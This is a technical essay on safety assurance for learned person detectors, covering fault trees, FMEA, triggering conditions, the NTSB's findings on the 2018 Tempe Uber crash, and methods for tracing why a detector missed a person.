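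Errors in ordinary software are systematic, like a detector's misses. When engineers find and correct one, such as a wrong minimum height for an abort, the failure rate they measured earlier no longer applies. The FAA therefore relies on development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors in the requirements, design and implementation.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains how the safety approaches for hardware and software fit together. Hardware must meet a quantitative safety objective, which is an upper limit on the average probability of a harmful event. For a failure with minor effects, the limit is one in 1,000 flight hours. Software receives a development assurance level, which determines how rigorous the development process must be. The more severe the possible harm, the lower the limit for hardware and the higher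 the level for software. The standard guidelines for airborne software deliberately avoid failure probabilities, and recommended practice leaves software errors out of fault trees.

This division works less well for a person detector. Development assurance works only if engineers can state what the software should do and correct any departure from it. Salay and colleagues point out that nobody can write a complete specification for recognising a pedestrian. An engineer can specify that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, but most of the knowledge has to come from example images, which never cover every case.

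A careful development process can reduce a detector's misses, but some remain. Werling and colleagues consider this a major obstacle to applying the car standard, which expects developers to resolve every error they find. Misses originate in the detector's design, as software errors do, but engineers have to accept some of them in service, as they do hardware failures.

### Does a learned detector have a failure probability?

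Pai argues that a missed detection does fit into a fault tree, using the example of a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign at an airport. The system's fault tree includes the detector's failure to confirm the sign, with a limit of 0.0002 per taxi operation. Pai acknowledges that this is "a departure from the conventional practice".

The argument begins with the fact that a trained detector which has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same image. In principle, someone could sort every possible image into those it gets right and those it gets wrong. Chance enters through the outside world, which determines the images that the camera records. The failure probability is then the combined probability of all the images that the detector gets wrong:

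P(failure) = Σ P(x) × w(x)

Here, x is a possible image, and w(x) is 1 if the detector gets that image wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The same reasoning works for whole landings. In the example, 0.78% of landings are dark, and the main detector misses everyone in them. It misses 0.22% of people in the other 99.22%, so it misses 1% of people overall, which is the figure in the tree.

This definition answers the objection that a systematic failure can't have a probability. But the probability depends on the operating conditions as well as the detector. If the operator adds winter evening flights and 20% of landings are now in the dark, the miss probability rises from 1% to about 20% without any change to the software. Pai therefore asks for a careful description of the operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is meant to work) and of how long those conditions will remain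 stable. Pai also concedes that successive images are not independent, which makes it harder to estimate the probability of a failure in flight from the error rate on images.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, likewise calculate a classifier's failure probability for a particular operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use. A miss probability calculated for one airfield therefore may not apply at another. They also use fault trees to divide a safety target for the whole system into targets for its components.

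Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, which reappeared in June 2026, considers fault trees unsuitable for AI systems. Khlaaf also objects to failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways a component can fail and trace the consequences. Khlaaf argues that both methods assume parts fail randomly at known rates. Software failures are systematic, and measuring them as if they were random is infeasible and does not uncover the design problems that cause them. Focusing on parts also misses failures that arise from how the whole system behaves.

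The claim of infeasibility is too strong for a fixed detector with a defined use. Khlaaf is largely concerned with general-purpose models, such as language models, which have so many uses that nobody can describe their inputs in advance. Khlaaf's proposed remedy is to define an operational design domain, which Pai also needs to define a failure probability. Khlaaf also describes machine-learning models as non-deterministic, but this does not apply to a detector that always produces the same output for the same image.

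Khlaaf is right, however, that a failure rate does not reveal a design problem. The 1% miss rate in the landing tree does not show that darkness causes 78 of every 100 misses. The criticism that these methods focus on parts applies more to FMEA than to fault trees, which start from harm caused by the whole system. Even so, a tree built from component failures can leave out accidents in which every component works. For example, the detector may find people standing around the pad, but the delivery goes ahead because the system checks only the pad itself.

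In its presentation, Edge Case Research proposes a compromise that accepts single failure probabilities for hardware but not for software or learned components. For these components, engineers record how failures vary in tests or in service, and a computer repeatedly draws values from the records to calculate a range of results for the top event. In the landing example, the records would show that the miss rate is usually 0.22% and occasionally 100%. But if the computer draws the two detectors' miss rates separately, the average risk is again 10 accidents per million landings. It has to draw both rates from the same landing conditions to account for the fact that they rise together. Edge Case Research also warns that the tree may omit conditions nobody has thought of.

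### Failure modes of a person detector

In a 2017 study, Salay and colleagues take a different view from Khlaaf. They accept that learned components have special faults, such as bad training data, but argue that these faults can only increase the error rate, and that the resulting failure is always "an incorrect output for some input". Most failures of ordinary software also have this form, so they conclude that the existing methods of failure analysis still apply.

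This definition is correct but too broad to be of much use in designing a landing system. A missed person and a false alarm are both incorrect outputs, but they have opposite effects on the aircraft. Whether an error is dangerous also depends on where it occurs. *The missing link* (2021), a later paper led by Salay, points out that a car's failure to detect a nearby vehicle may be hazardous, while missing a distant one may not matter. It therefore groups errors into patterns and considers only the hazardous ones in the safety argument.

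Engineers can make such distinctions with FMEA. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) applies the method to cameras and describes four stages. Engineers identify the possible failure modes, establish the causes and effects of each, rank them by probability and severity, and take action against the worst. Salay and colleagues developed a version for classifiers, classification failure mode and effects analysis (CFMEA). According to the survey *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), CFMEA identifies failure modes and risk levels in the perception models of automated vehicles.

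An ordinary FMEA of the landing detector might include these entries:

| Failure mode | Effect on the landing | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the person throughout the approach | The aircraft lands on them unless the backup intervenes | Prohibit landings in the conditions where this happens |
| Finds the person only in the last few metres | The aircraft may be too low to stop in time | Test detection at every height of the descent |
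| Boxes the person but labels them "clothes" | The autopilot treats the area as clear | Abort for any unexpected object |
| Reports a person on an empty pad | The aircraft diverts, perhaps with little battery left | Look again from another position |

All four are incorrect outputs, but each needs a different remedy. The list is only as complete as the engineers' knowledge of how the detector behaves, and ranking the failures still requires an estimate of how often each one occurs.

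*Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025) applies the method to the development process instead of the finished model. An engineer could list "too few night images in the training data" as a failure of data collection, with missed people after sunset as its effect. This entry identifies something the developers can change. Listing it doesn't prove that the shortage of night images caused a particular missed detection, and adding more may not be enough, as Vinaykumar and Kamasani found when they retrained their detectors on darkened images.

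Including a basic event labelled "detector miss" in a fault tree lets engineers work out how much of the risk depends on the detector, which other events must coincide with a miss, and how low the miss rate must be to meet a target. It does not identify the conditions in which misses occur, whether the backup fails in the same conditions, or what the developers should change. Engineers can replace the event with separate ones for misses in darkness, in rain or under trees, each with its own probability. These show when the detector is likely to miss someone, but do not explain why it misses one person in the dark and finds another.

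## Why is the cause of a miss so hard to establish?

Engineers can often find the conditions in which a detector misses people, but they can seldom show why it missed one particular person. There is usually no broken part, and no written rule for recognising people against which they could check the software. Even when retraining fixes the problem, the cause remains uncertain because retraining changes the whole network. Engineers can still make many safety decisions without knowing the cause, because they can keep an aircraft out of conditions in which its detector does badly.

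### A cracked mount and a missed hiker

Suppose a drone crashes after a motor comes loose, and investigators find the motor mount broken in two. Under a microscope, the broken surface shows the fine lines that metal fatigue leaves as a crack grows. The mount is 2 millimetres thick, but the drawing requires 3. To test whether the thin mount caused the failure, the investigators shake thin mounts and correct ones on a rig until they break. If the thin ones last about as long as the drone did and the correct ones last far longer, the thin mount is very probably the cause. The manufacturer can then replace that one part and leave the rest of the drone as it was.

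Suppose a drone photographs a hiker lying at the edge of a wood at dusk, and its detector reports nobody. Another team finds the hiker two days later, and an engineer goes back to the photograph and sees the hiker in it. The camera worked, and the software ran as released. The detector gave the area containing the hiker a score of 0.38, below its threshold of 0.45 for reporting a person.

An engineer investigating a missed detection knows that the output was wrong, but has no broken part to examine and no design specification to check the network's inner workings against. It also isn't clear what to repair. If the network missed a hiker at dusk, retraining it on more photographs taken at dusk may correct that error, but it will also change the network in many other ways.

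### No broken part and no broken rule

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, often millions of numbers adjusted during training. In the hiker's case, no part departed from its design. Every weight had its trained value, and the processor did the arithmetic correctly.

Engineers can attribute a miss to weaknesses in the network itself only after ruling out ordinary faults, such as a damaged copy of the network, a smeared lens or a program that swaps red and blue. Comparing the installed file with the released one and running the photograph on another computer would expose some of these faults. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) leaves them to existing safety standards and deals with the weaknesses of a network that runs as intended.

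A motor mount can also fail even when it is built as designed, if the designer underestimated the vibration. Investigators can find that mistake because the designer wrote down what the mount had to withstand. Developers of a person classifier have only example images to define what a person is. As Burton points out, a requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" doesn't specify who counts as a pedestrian, how far away or how well hidden they may be, or how many misses in a row are tolerable.

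Pai describes the problem using two functions. The network computes a function f, which turns an image x into an answer. The true function g gives the right answer for every image, so the network is correct if f(x) = g(x) for all of them. But g is usually unknown. People can find its value for one photograph by looking at it, which is how the engineer knows that the detector missed the hiker, but they can't write g down as a rule and check the network's calculation against it.

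Engineers can write partial requirements. Burton gives them this form, for every input i to a system M:

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

An assume-guarantee requirement states the conditions a system assumes (A) and what it guarantees when they hold (G). For example, a landing detector might have to report, within five images, anyone who is in daylight, at least 40 pixels tall and at least half visible. Missing such a person at noon is then a failure of the detector. Missing a hiker at dusk is not, and the mistake may lie with whoever sent the drone out so late. Investigators can therefore use the requirement to determine whether the detector failed, but not which of its weights or which part of its training caused the failure.

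### Several causes at once

Many things contribute to a score. The table shows what the hiker's score might have been if one of them had been different. The numbers are invented.

| Change | Score | Does the detector report the hiker? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | No |
| Threshold of 0.35 instead of 0.45 | 0.38 | Yes |
| More dusk photographs in training | 0.58 | Yes |
| A sharper lens | 0.49 | Yes |
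| Half an hour more daylight | 0.52 | Yes |
| An orange jacket instead of a grey one | 0.57 | Yes |
| No branch across the hiker's legs | 0.43 | No |

Any one of five changes would have prevented the miss, so each could reasonably be called its cause. The branch also lowered the score, but removing it alone would not have prevented the miss.

A single miss can have more than one correct explanation, depending on which successful detection an engineer compares it with. If a detector misses a hiker but finds a companion lying a few metres away in an orange jacket, the jacket explains the difference. If the detector also found the same hiker in a photograph from that afternoon, the light explains why it fails in one image and not the other.

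The broken mount had several causes too, because it would have lasted longer if the pilot had landed more gently. But its drawing gives investigators a standard to compare it with. Recognising people has no such specification, so the engineer has to choose a comparison, and a camera supplier and a software developer may choose different ones.

Some of these comparisons are easy to make. The engineer can lower the threshold or brighten the photograph and run the detector again. Changes to how the detector was developed are harder to test. In *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, a paper on automated driving, Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020) trace weaknesses in a network to how developers specify its operating conditions and data, design it, train it and process its output. They also trace weaknesses to the principles on which all current networks work,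 which they accept as given.

A noticeable feature of a photograph may also have played no part in the miss. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023), a method for analysing errors in automated cars, gives the example of an obstacle's colour, which changes the camera's image but may or may not be responsible for a particular miss. If a missed person wore a grey jacket against grey rock, the similar colours are a plausible explanation, but an engineer would still need to test it.

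The cause is even harder to establish when the detector misses a person in several consecutive images, an error that Czarnecki and Kuwajima say can cause a collision. During a landing, the detector might miss someone at first because they are too small in the picture, then because of glare, and finally because they fill too much of the frame. The series of misses then has no single cause, even if engineers can explain each one.

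### Discovering a miss

When a detector misses someone, it records no detections, just as it does over an empty hillside. By contrast, a flight computer that loses contact with a motor can record an error and the time. People have to learn about the missed person from another source, such as a missing hiker who walks out of the woods or a volunteer who notices a boot in a photograph. By then, the operator may have deleted the images.

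Known misses are probably not typical of all misses. A person the detector missed is more likely to be found by other means in the open than under dense trees, so engineers who study only known misses may learn least about the places where the detector does worst.

Better records would help with part of the problem. If the detector saves its images and low-scoring bounding boxes, an engineer who later learns that it missed a hiker can look up the score it gave the hiker, such as 0.38. But the records would also contain thousands of low scores for rocks and bushes, so an engineer who didn't know about the hiker couldn't tell from the scores that one of them was for a person.

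### Replaying and retraining

The cause of a miss is hard to establish because nobody knows what most of the intermediate values in a network's calculation should be. An engineer who has the original image can easily reproduce the miss, since a fixed network gives the same output each time, and can follow every step of the calculation. In ordinary software, reproducing a failure can be most of the work, because the programmer can then step through the program until a value first goes wrong. Sämann and colleagues say networks lack explainability, since nobody can say rigorously which features of the image mattered or which rules led to the result.

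A replay is still useful. If the detector finds the hiker this time, the network probably didn't cause the miss, and the engineer should look for a dropped image or an overloaded processor. If the detector repeats the miss, the engineer can find out which stage lost the hiker. Other tools can show more of what happened inside the network. But a finding such as "the classifier stage gave the hiker a low score" describes the miss more precisely without explaining the low score.

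Fixing a miss by retraining the network does not establish what caused it. Suppose the engineer suspects a shortage of dusk photographs, adds 500 and retrains the network, and it now finds the hiker. The dusk photographs may have made the difference, but so may having 500 more photographs of any kind, or a different random starting point. If the missed photograph was among the 500, the network may have memorised it. The effects of retraining are also not confined to dusk, because training adjusts the weights together. In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's experiment, darker training images also changed the results in other conditions.

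A better test would compare groups of networks. The engineer could train ten with 500 extra dusk photographs and ten with 500 extra daylight ones, then test all twenty on new dusk photographs. If the first group missed 20% of people and the second 45%, the engineer could conclude that a shortage of dusk photographs causes misses at dusk. The engineer would learn much less about the one hiker, because some networks in the second group would probably find that hiker and some in the first would miss them.

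### Ordinary software also fails in complicated ways

Many of these difficulties are familiar to programmers. Khlaaf gives the example of a race condition, in which two parts of a program running at the same time wrongly use the same stored value. The result can depend on tiny differences in timing, so the failure may appear once a month and disappear when a programmer tries to repeat it, which can make it much harder to reproduce than a detector's miss. A large program's specification can also be incomplete.

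Once the programmer finds the fault, they can point to the lines responsible, explain how they produce the wrong result, and make one part of the program wait for the other. The other lines stay the same, and tests can confirm that the failure has gone. Khlaaf quotes the car standard ISO 26262, which describes a systematic software failure as having a "certain cause that can only be eliminated by a change of the design". A detector's miss also calls for a change of design, but engineers usually have no faulty line to change.

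### A weakness and a triggering condition

Car engineers have a way of working without an established cause. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, covers systems that can cause harm even when nothing has broken. It deals with functional insufficiencies, which are either gaps in the specification or limits on performance, and leaves ordinary faults to ISO 26262. Czarnecki and Kuwajima give a detection range too short for the roads in question as an example of a specification gap, and too low a detection rate as an example of a performance limit.

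*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that an insufficiency leads to harm only in certain circumstances, which the standard calls triggering conditions. For the missed hiker, the insufficiency is poor detection in dim light, and the triggering condition is a person lying at the edge of a wood at dusk. Czarnecki and Kuwajima include both the missed object and anything that helps to hide it, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance, in the triggering condition.

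ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) extends this approach to learned components. According to *Output Type Before Quality* (2026), the ISO document describes how the trigger exposes a weakness or fault, causing the component to produce an error that can spread through the rest of the system. Burton adds that limits in the training data or the network's design cause the weakness, and that the error becomes dangerous if later checks fail to catch it.

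Each step suggests a remedy. The developer can collect dusk photographs, the operator can stop flying at dusk, and the search team can have an analyst look through the evening's images. None of them needs to know what any of the model's weights does. Medicine may adopt a similar approach, since *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), which proposes a way to review failures of clinical AI, also separates a failure's trigger from the mechanism it exposed.

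An explanation such as "poor detection in dim light" is circular if the only evidence for it is that the detector missed people in dim light. To test it, engineers need to compare otherwise similar images with and without the suspected condition. Suppose a detector misses 40 of 100 people at dusk and 5 of 100 in a closely matched group in daylight. If the groups differ only in light, at least 35 of the 40 people missed at dusk would have been detected in daylight. This is strong evidence that dusk causes misses, but engineers still can't tell from it which of the 40 misses dusk caused.

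The approach also depends on identifying the condition that triggered the miss. Detectors sometimes miss a person who is in good light and plain view, while finding similar people nearby. An engineer can call everything in that image the triggering condition, but then the operator has no specific condition to avoid. Burton concedes that the difficulty of explaining a network's results limits the search for causes.

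For a learned component, "root cause" makes most sense as a development choice that raises the rate of a certain kind of miss and that developers can change. Training on too few dusk photographs, for example, can be the root cause of a high miss rate at dusk. Calling it the root cause of a single miss overstates what it explains, because the same classifier still detects many other people at dusk.

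### What investigators could establish at Tempe

A fatal road accident shows how much a thorough investigation can establish. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated the crash.

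The investigators knew a person was there and had detailed records of how the car's system had classified her. According to the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the system labelled her a vehicle. Over the next 4.4 seconds the label changed repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", which meant an unknown object. The system never labelled her a pedestrian, and it reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

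The NTSB could trace how these labels affected the system's later steps because those steps followed rules that engineers had chosen. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions and usually treated it as stationary. When the label stayed "vehicle" or "bicycle" for longer, the system predicted that the object would continue along the adjacent lane. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second as a precaution against false alarms, and its design ruled out maximum braking if that could only make a collision less severe, not prevent it.

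The labels are harder to explain, and the NTSB gives two accounts of them. In describing the recorded data, it attributes the failure to classify the woman to the missing crosswalk and to a design that didn't account for jaywalkers. In its analysis, it says that identifying objects is challenging for any automated driving system. The missing crosswalk explains why the system didn't predict that she would cross, but it doesn't by itself explain the label "vehicle", because the system could recognise pedestrians away from crosswalks and even predict their crossing from their movement. The second account applies to every such system, so it doesn't explain why this one failed with this woman.

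The classifier may have missed the woman for several reasons. The bicycle she was pushing may have changed her outline, or the training data may have contained few people pushing bicycles. To find out which, someone would have had to vary one thing at a time, for example by running the classifier on the same scene without the bicycle.

Uber ran a later version of the software on the sensor data from the crash. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said this version would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the impact, at a distance of about 88 metres, and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This suggests that the sensor data was sufficient to recognise her. But the new version also kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, handled emergencies differently and contained other changes, so its success doesn't show which change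 corrected the label, just as the retrained network's success didn't explain the missed hiker.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. According to the manufacturer's simulations, that system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

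In its findings, the NTSB treated the classifier as a limitation that Uber should have planned for. The company's test cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, and their operators had encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. The NTSB could therefore fault Uber for having too few safeguards without knowing why the system chose the wrong labels. This resembles the reasoning in ISO 21448, where a known weakness and a foreseeable triggering condition are reason enough to act.

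Manzini and Murphy's account of the aerial search for Patricia Wu-Murad contains much less evidence of this kind, even about the searchers whom the detector missed. To investigate one of those misses in the same way, engineers would need the original frame, the searcher's position in it and the detector's scores for that position. They could then establish what the detector did, but they would still have to explain why it scored a visible person too low.

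## How far can engineers trace a miss inside the detector?

Engineers can usually find the stage at which a detector lost a person. Most often, the detector had a box in the right place but scored it too low. The reason for the low score is much harder to find. Several methods produce possible reasons, but many of these are wrong, so engineers have to test each one on new images before acting on it.

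### Sorting errors by the reported boxes

An engineer can learn something about a miss from the detector's output alone. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, compare the reported boxes with the boxes that humans drew, and sort the errors into six types. Three of these cover misses:

- In a classification error, a box overlaps the person with an IoU of at least 0.5 but has another label, such as "bag".
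- In a localisation error, a box labelled "person" overlaps them with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5.
- A missed object is one that has neither kind of box.

The other three types mainly describe false alarms, such as a second box on a person the detector has already found.

Bolya and colleagues compare the error types by correcting all errors of one type, recalculating the detector's average precision, and then undoing the correction before trying the next type. Earlier tools kept each correction in place while adding the next, which exaggerated the importance of whichever type came last.

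The result shows which errors lower the detector's benchmark score most, but average precision counts false alarms as well as misses. It doesn't show which errors would endanger someone on a landing pad. Bolya and colleagues point out that an error's importance depends on the task. For example, a doctor can correct the outline of a tumour by hand, while a robot that grasps an object needs its exact position.

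TIDE works with any detector because it needs only the output file. For the same reason, it can't distinguish between internal failures that produce the same output.

### Five ways to lose a person

In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) examined the boxes and scores a detector calculates before it reports anything. Their method applies to detectors that start from anchor boxes, a dense grid of preset rectangles covering the image. Faster R-CNN selects the most promising anchor boxes as its proposed regions, while RetinaNet, a single-stage detector, keeps them all. Both then adjust the boxes to fit the objects more tightly, score each box for every object class, and remove duplicates by non-maximum suppression.

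For each missed person, the engineer works backwards through these stages:

1. Look for adjusted boxes that overlap the person with an IoU of at least 0.5. If there are none, go to step 4.
2. Check the "person" scores of these boxes. If any score reaches the threshold, which Miller and colleagues set at 0.3, the detector had a good box and suppressed it in favour of a worse one.
3. Otherwise, check the same boxes' scores for other classes. If one reaches the threshold, the detector mistook the person for another object. If none does, it treated the person as background.
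4. Look at the boxes as they were before adjustment. If one overlapped the person enough, the detector adjusted it badly. If none did, the detector never proposed a region for the person.

Suppose someone lying on a landing pad fills a box 40 pixels wide and 80 high. Before suppression, the detector has two boxes of that size near the person. The boxes' scores are invented for this example.

| | Box A | Box B |
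|---|---|---|
| Distance too far to the right | 6 pixels | 16 pixels |
| IoU with the person | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| "Person" score | 0.35 | 0.80 |

Box A passes step 1, and its score of 0.35 passes the threshold in step 2, so the detector had a good box. But boxes A and B overlap with an IoU of 0.6, so non-maximum suppression removed A and kept B, which had the higher score. B overlaps the person too little to count as a hit, so the tester records a miss and a false alarm. Miller and colleagues attribute this kind of miss to the classifier stage, because the better-placed box should have had the higher score.

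The detector placed box A well, but TIDE would classify the same miss as a localisation error, which suggests that the detector is bad at placing boxes. If A had scored 0.20 instead, Miller and colleagues' method would attribute the miss to the detector treating the person as background. TIDE would still classify it as a localisation error, because B would still be the only reported box. Miller and colleagues found that most apparent localisation errors came from the classifier stage, so an engineer who relied on TIDE's label might spend months improving the wrong part of the detector.

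### Where the detectors lost objects

Miller and colleagues first tested Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the 36,335 objects and RetinaNet missed 32.7%. The table shows where in each detector the misses occurred.

| What happened | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No region proposed | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| Region badly adjusted | 2.5% | 0.1% |
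| Object scored as background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| Object scored as another class | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Good box suppressed by a worse one | 7.1% | 6.6% |

The last three rows all involve the classifier stage, which therefore accounts for 77.5% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 94% of RetinaNet's. RetinaNet seldom lacks a region because it considers 163,206 boxes for an image of 640 by 480 pixels, while Faster R-CNN passes only 1,000 to its classifier.

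The shares changed in some other settings. In images that robots took underground during a search competition, background confusion caused 82.8% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 94.6% of RetinaNet's. The robots were looking for survivors and eight kinds of object, such as backpacks and drills, so these figures don't describe people alone. When a humanoid robot looked at books, bottles and cups that someone was turning in front of it, the detectors' misses came mostly from mistaking one object for another. In internet photographs of dimly lit scenes, the shares were similar to those for COCO.

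An engineer can't assume that a drone's detector fails the same way as one tested on a benchmark. A detector trained to find only people, for instance, has no other class to mistake them for.

Later results also point to low scores as a cause of misses. *SparseVoxelDet* (2026) describes a detector that finds drones, not people, using a camera that records changes in brightness. Of its 15,215 misses, 67.6% had a well-placed box that scored too low, 21.7% had only poorly placed boxes, 8.7% had a well-placed box that non-maximum suppression removed, and 2.0% had no overlapping box.

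The HERIDAL results of Venkat and Anjali allow a rough comparison for people seen from the air. Their small YOLO model had a box in the right place for 81% of the people but reported only 45% of them. It therefore had a usable box for about two-thirds of the people it missed. Lowering the threshold would not have helped with the other third.

### What the name of a stage leaves out

Engineers who know that the detector scored a person as background know where the person was lost, but not the root cause. They may not even know which part of the network needs work. The classifier stage scores a region using features that earlier layers extract from the image, and Miller and colleagues do not count those layers as a possible place of failure. If the early layers blur a small person into the surrounding rock, the method still attributes the miss to the classifier stage. Miller and colleagues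 tried three different sets of early layers, and the shares barely changed. This suggests that the choice between those three matters little, but all three may lose the same details.

The diagnosis also depends on the threshold. In the landing example, box A scored 0.35. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.45 would change the diagnosis from a suppressed good box to a person treated as background, even though every number inside the network would stay the same.

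### Detectors without anchor boxes

The five categories don't fit transformer-based detectors such as RT-DETR, which many engineers now use. These detectors have no anchor boxes. They start with a fixed number of queries, which are sets of numbers, and a series of decoder stages turns each query into one possible detection. RT-DETR also works without non-maximum suppression, as *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) explains, so it can't lose a good box that way.

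A transformer detector can lose an object between decoder stages, however. *High-Frequency Semantics and Geometric Priors for End-to-End Detection Transformers* (2025) followed RT-DETR's predictions on drone images through three stages. In one image, the confidence for a truck fell from 0.62 after the first stage to 0.06 after the second. The paper compared the last stage with the two before it and reported a "fading rate" of 33.84% for correct predictions. *Enhanced Knowledge Distillation for Detection Transformer via Teacher Prediction Refinement* (2026) found fading in three other transformer detectors, and it increased from stage to stage. That paper counts a correct prediction as fading if both its overlap with the object and its confidence fall at the next stage. Fading doesn't always cause a miss, because the final score may still be above the threshold.

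*Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) reconstructed input images from the internal values of DETR, an early transformer detector, at successive stages. Objects that DETR missed gradually disappeared from the reconstructions, and an analysis of 200 randomly chosen errors supported this pattern. An engineer could use such images to see roughly the stage at which a person disappeared. But a trained network produces the reconstructions, and it may fail to draw something that the detector still represents.

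### Changing the image

To find out why a missed person got a low score, an engineer can change one thing in the image and run the detector again. This is the most direct test of a suspected cause, and it works on any detector. Engineers can also use similar changes to check whether a detector meets a requirement.

Photographs of real people seldom isolate the effect of one factor, because several tend to change at once, as they did in Venkat and Anjali's clips of a motionless person. Computer-generated images avoid this problem. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (2026) tested detectors on 968 rendered people, each shown in five versions of the same scene. Changing only the pose, from an ordinary one to a rarer one, lowered the recall of OWLv2, an open-vocabulary detector, by 14.7 percentage points.

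Even this change altered height as well as pose, because a crouching person is shorter in the image than a standing one. When the researchers compared people whose bounding boxes had the same height, OWLv2's recall still fell by 10.0 points, so size explains only part of the loss. OWLv2's results were less certain on a restricted subset of the people, and a detector may respond differently to rendered people than to real ones.

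A change that makes the detector find someone doesn't necessarily show why it missed them. Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher (2026), in *Differences in Detection*, added random noise to COCO photographs and compared which objects one detector found with and without it. The noise caused many new misses, as expected, but the detector also found some objects that it had missed in the clean photographs, even though a lack of noise is not a plausible cause of those misses.

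This probably happens because many scores lie close to the threshold, where almost any change can push them over it. Suppose brightening the image of a missed hiker raises the score from 0.38 to 0.47, just above a threshold of 0.45. Before concluding that poor light caused the miss, the engineer should try changes that ought not to matter, such as shifting the image by a few pixels. If those also produce scores between 0.33 and 0.48, the higher score is only weak evidence that light was the cause. Repeating the test on images of a hundred missed people would show whether brightening pushes scores over the threshold more often than the irrelevant changes do.

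### Heat maps

A saliency map, or heat map, colours the parts of an image that most affected a score. D-RISE makes one by hiding random parts of the image thousands of times and recording how the detector's output changes. Grad-CAM uses the network's internal values to calculate which areas raised the score.

Different methods can give different maps for the same error. To compare them, researchers start with a blank or blurred image and restore the original piece by piece, beginning with the parts the map ranks highest. If the map is right, the detector's score should rise quickly. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (2024) applied this test to images in which an open-vocabulary detector had misplaced its box. D-RISE scored 0.35 and Grad-CAM 0.15, where a higher score means the map ranked the important parts better. The paper's own method beat D-RISE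 by 54.7% on misclassified objects in COCO. An engineer who used only Grad-CAM could easily have looked at the wrong part of the image.

Misses are especially hard to map because a map explains the score of one box, and the detector has reported no box for the person. *EIVE* (2026) examines the easiest case, in which DETR drew an almost perfect box around an object (IoU above 0.9) but gave it the wrong label. The maps showed that DETR had often relied too much on the object's surroundings. When a person has no good box, the engineer must choose a low-scoring box to explain, and a different choice may produce a different map.

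A heat map can also show that a detector responded weakly without showing why. *FireRescue* (2025) compares two detectors on drone images of fire scenes and concludes that the weaker one's maps "clearly reveal the reason for its missed detections". But the maps show almost no response where the missed fire trucks are, which is to be expected when a detector misses a truck. They don't show whether smoke, size or a lack of similar trucks in training made the response weak.

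Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some methods produce much the same map whatever the network or its training data. They compare these maps to edge detection, which traces the outlines in any picture without a trained network. A map that neatly outlines a hiker can therefore look convincing even if it reflects nothing the detector has learned. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some of these failures may come from the tasks used in the tests rather than the methods. They agree, however, that nobody has a good general way to tell whether a map is right.

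In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran such checks on three detectors. They found that the results depended more on the detector than on the mapping method, and also varied between classes of object. A team that wants to use heat maps on its own person detector would have to repeat the checks on that detector, for people. Even then, a map is best used to suggest a change to the image that the engineer can test.

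### Grouping misses by condition

An engineer can collect thousands of misses and look for what they have in common, instead of explaining just one. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues did this with pedestrians in street and railway images (*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, 2025). They used CLIP, a network that matches images to text, to label each pedestrian by features such as age, clothing colour and blur. A search program then tried every label and every pair of labels to find the groups with the most misses.

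In photographs taken from cars, Faster R-CNN missed about 6% of the pedestrians. It missed an estimated 22% in one of the five worst groups, which contained 14% of the pedestrians. Partly hidden bodies, skin colour and clothing colour recurred among the weak groups. The researchers had removed the smallest pedestrians, partly because size would have dominated the search for weak groups. Most people in aerial images appear small, so the same step there would exclude many of them.

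The labels are unreliable. In these photographs, CLIP recognised only about 30% of the pedestrians in bright clothes. Gannamaneni and colleagues checked 60 images per label by hand and used the results to correct the estimated miss rates, but the correction assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. Their experiments show that the mistakes are sometimes related, and both networks may well make mistakes on the same dark, blurred figures.

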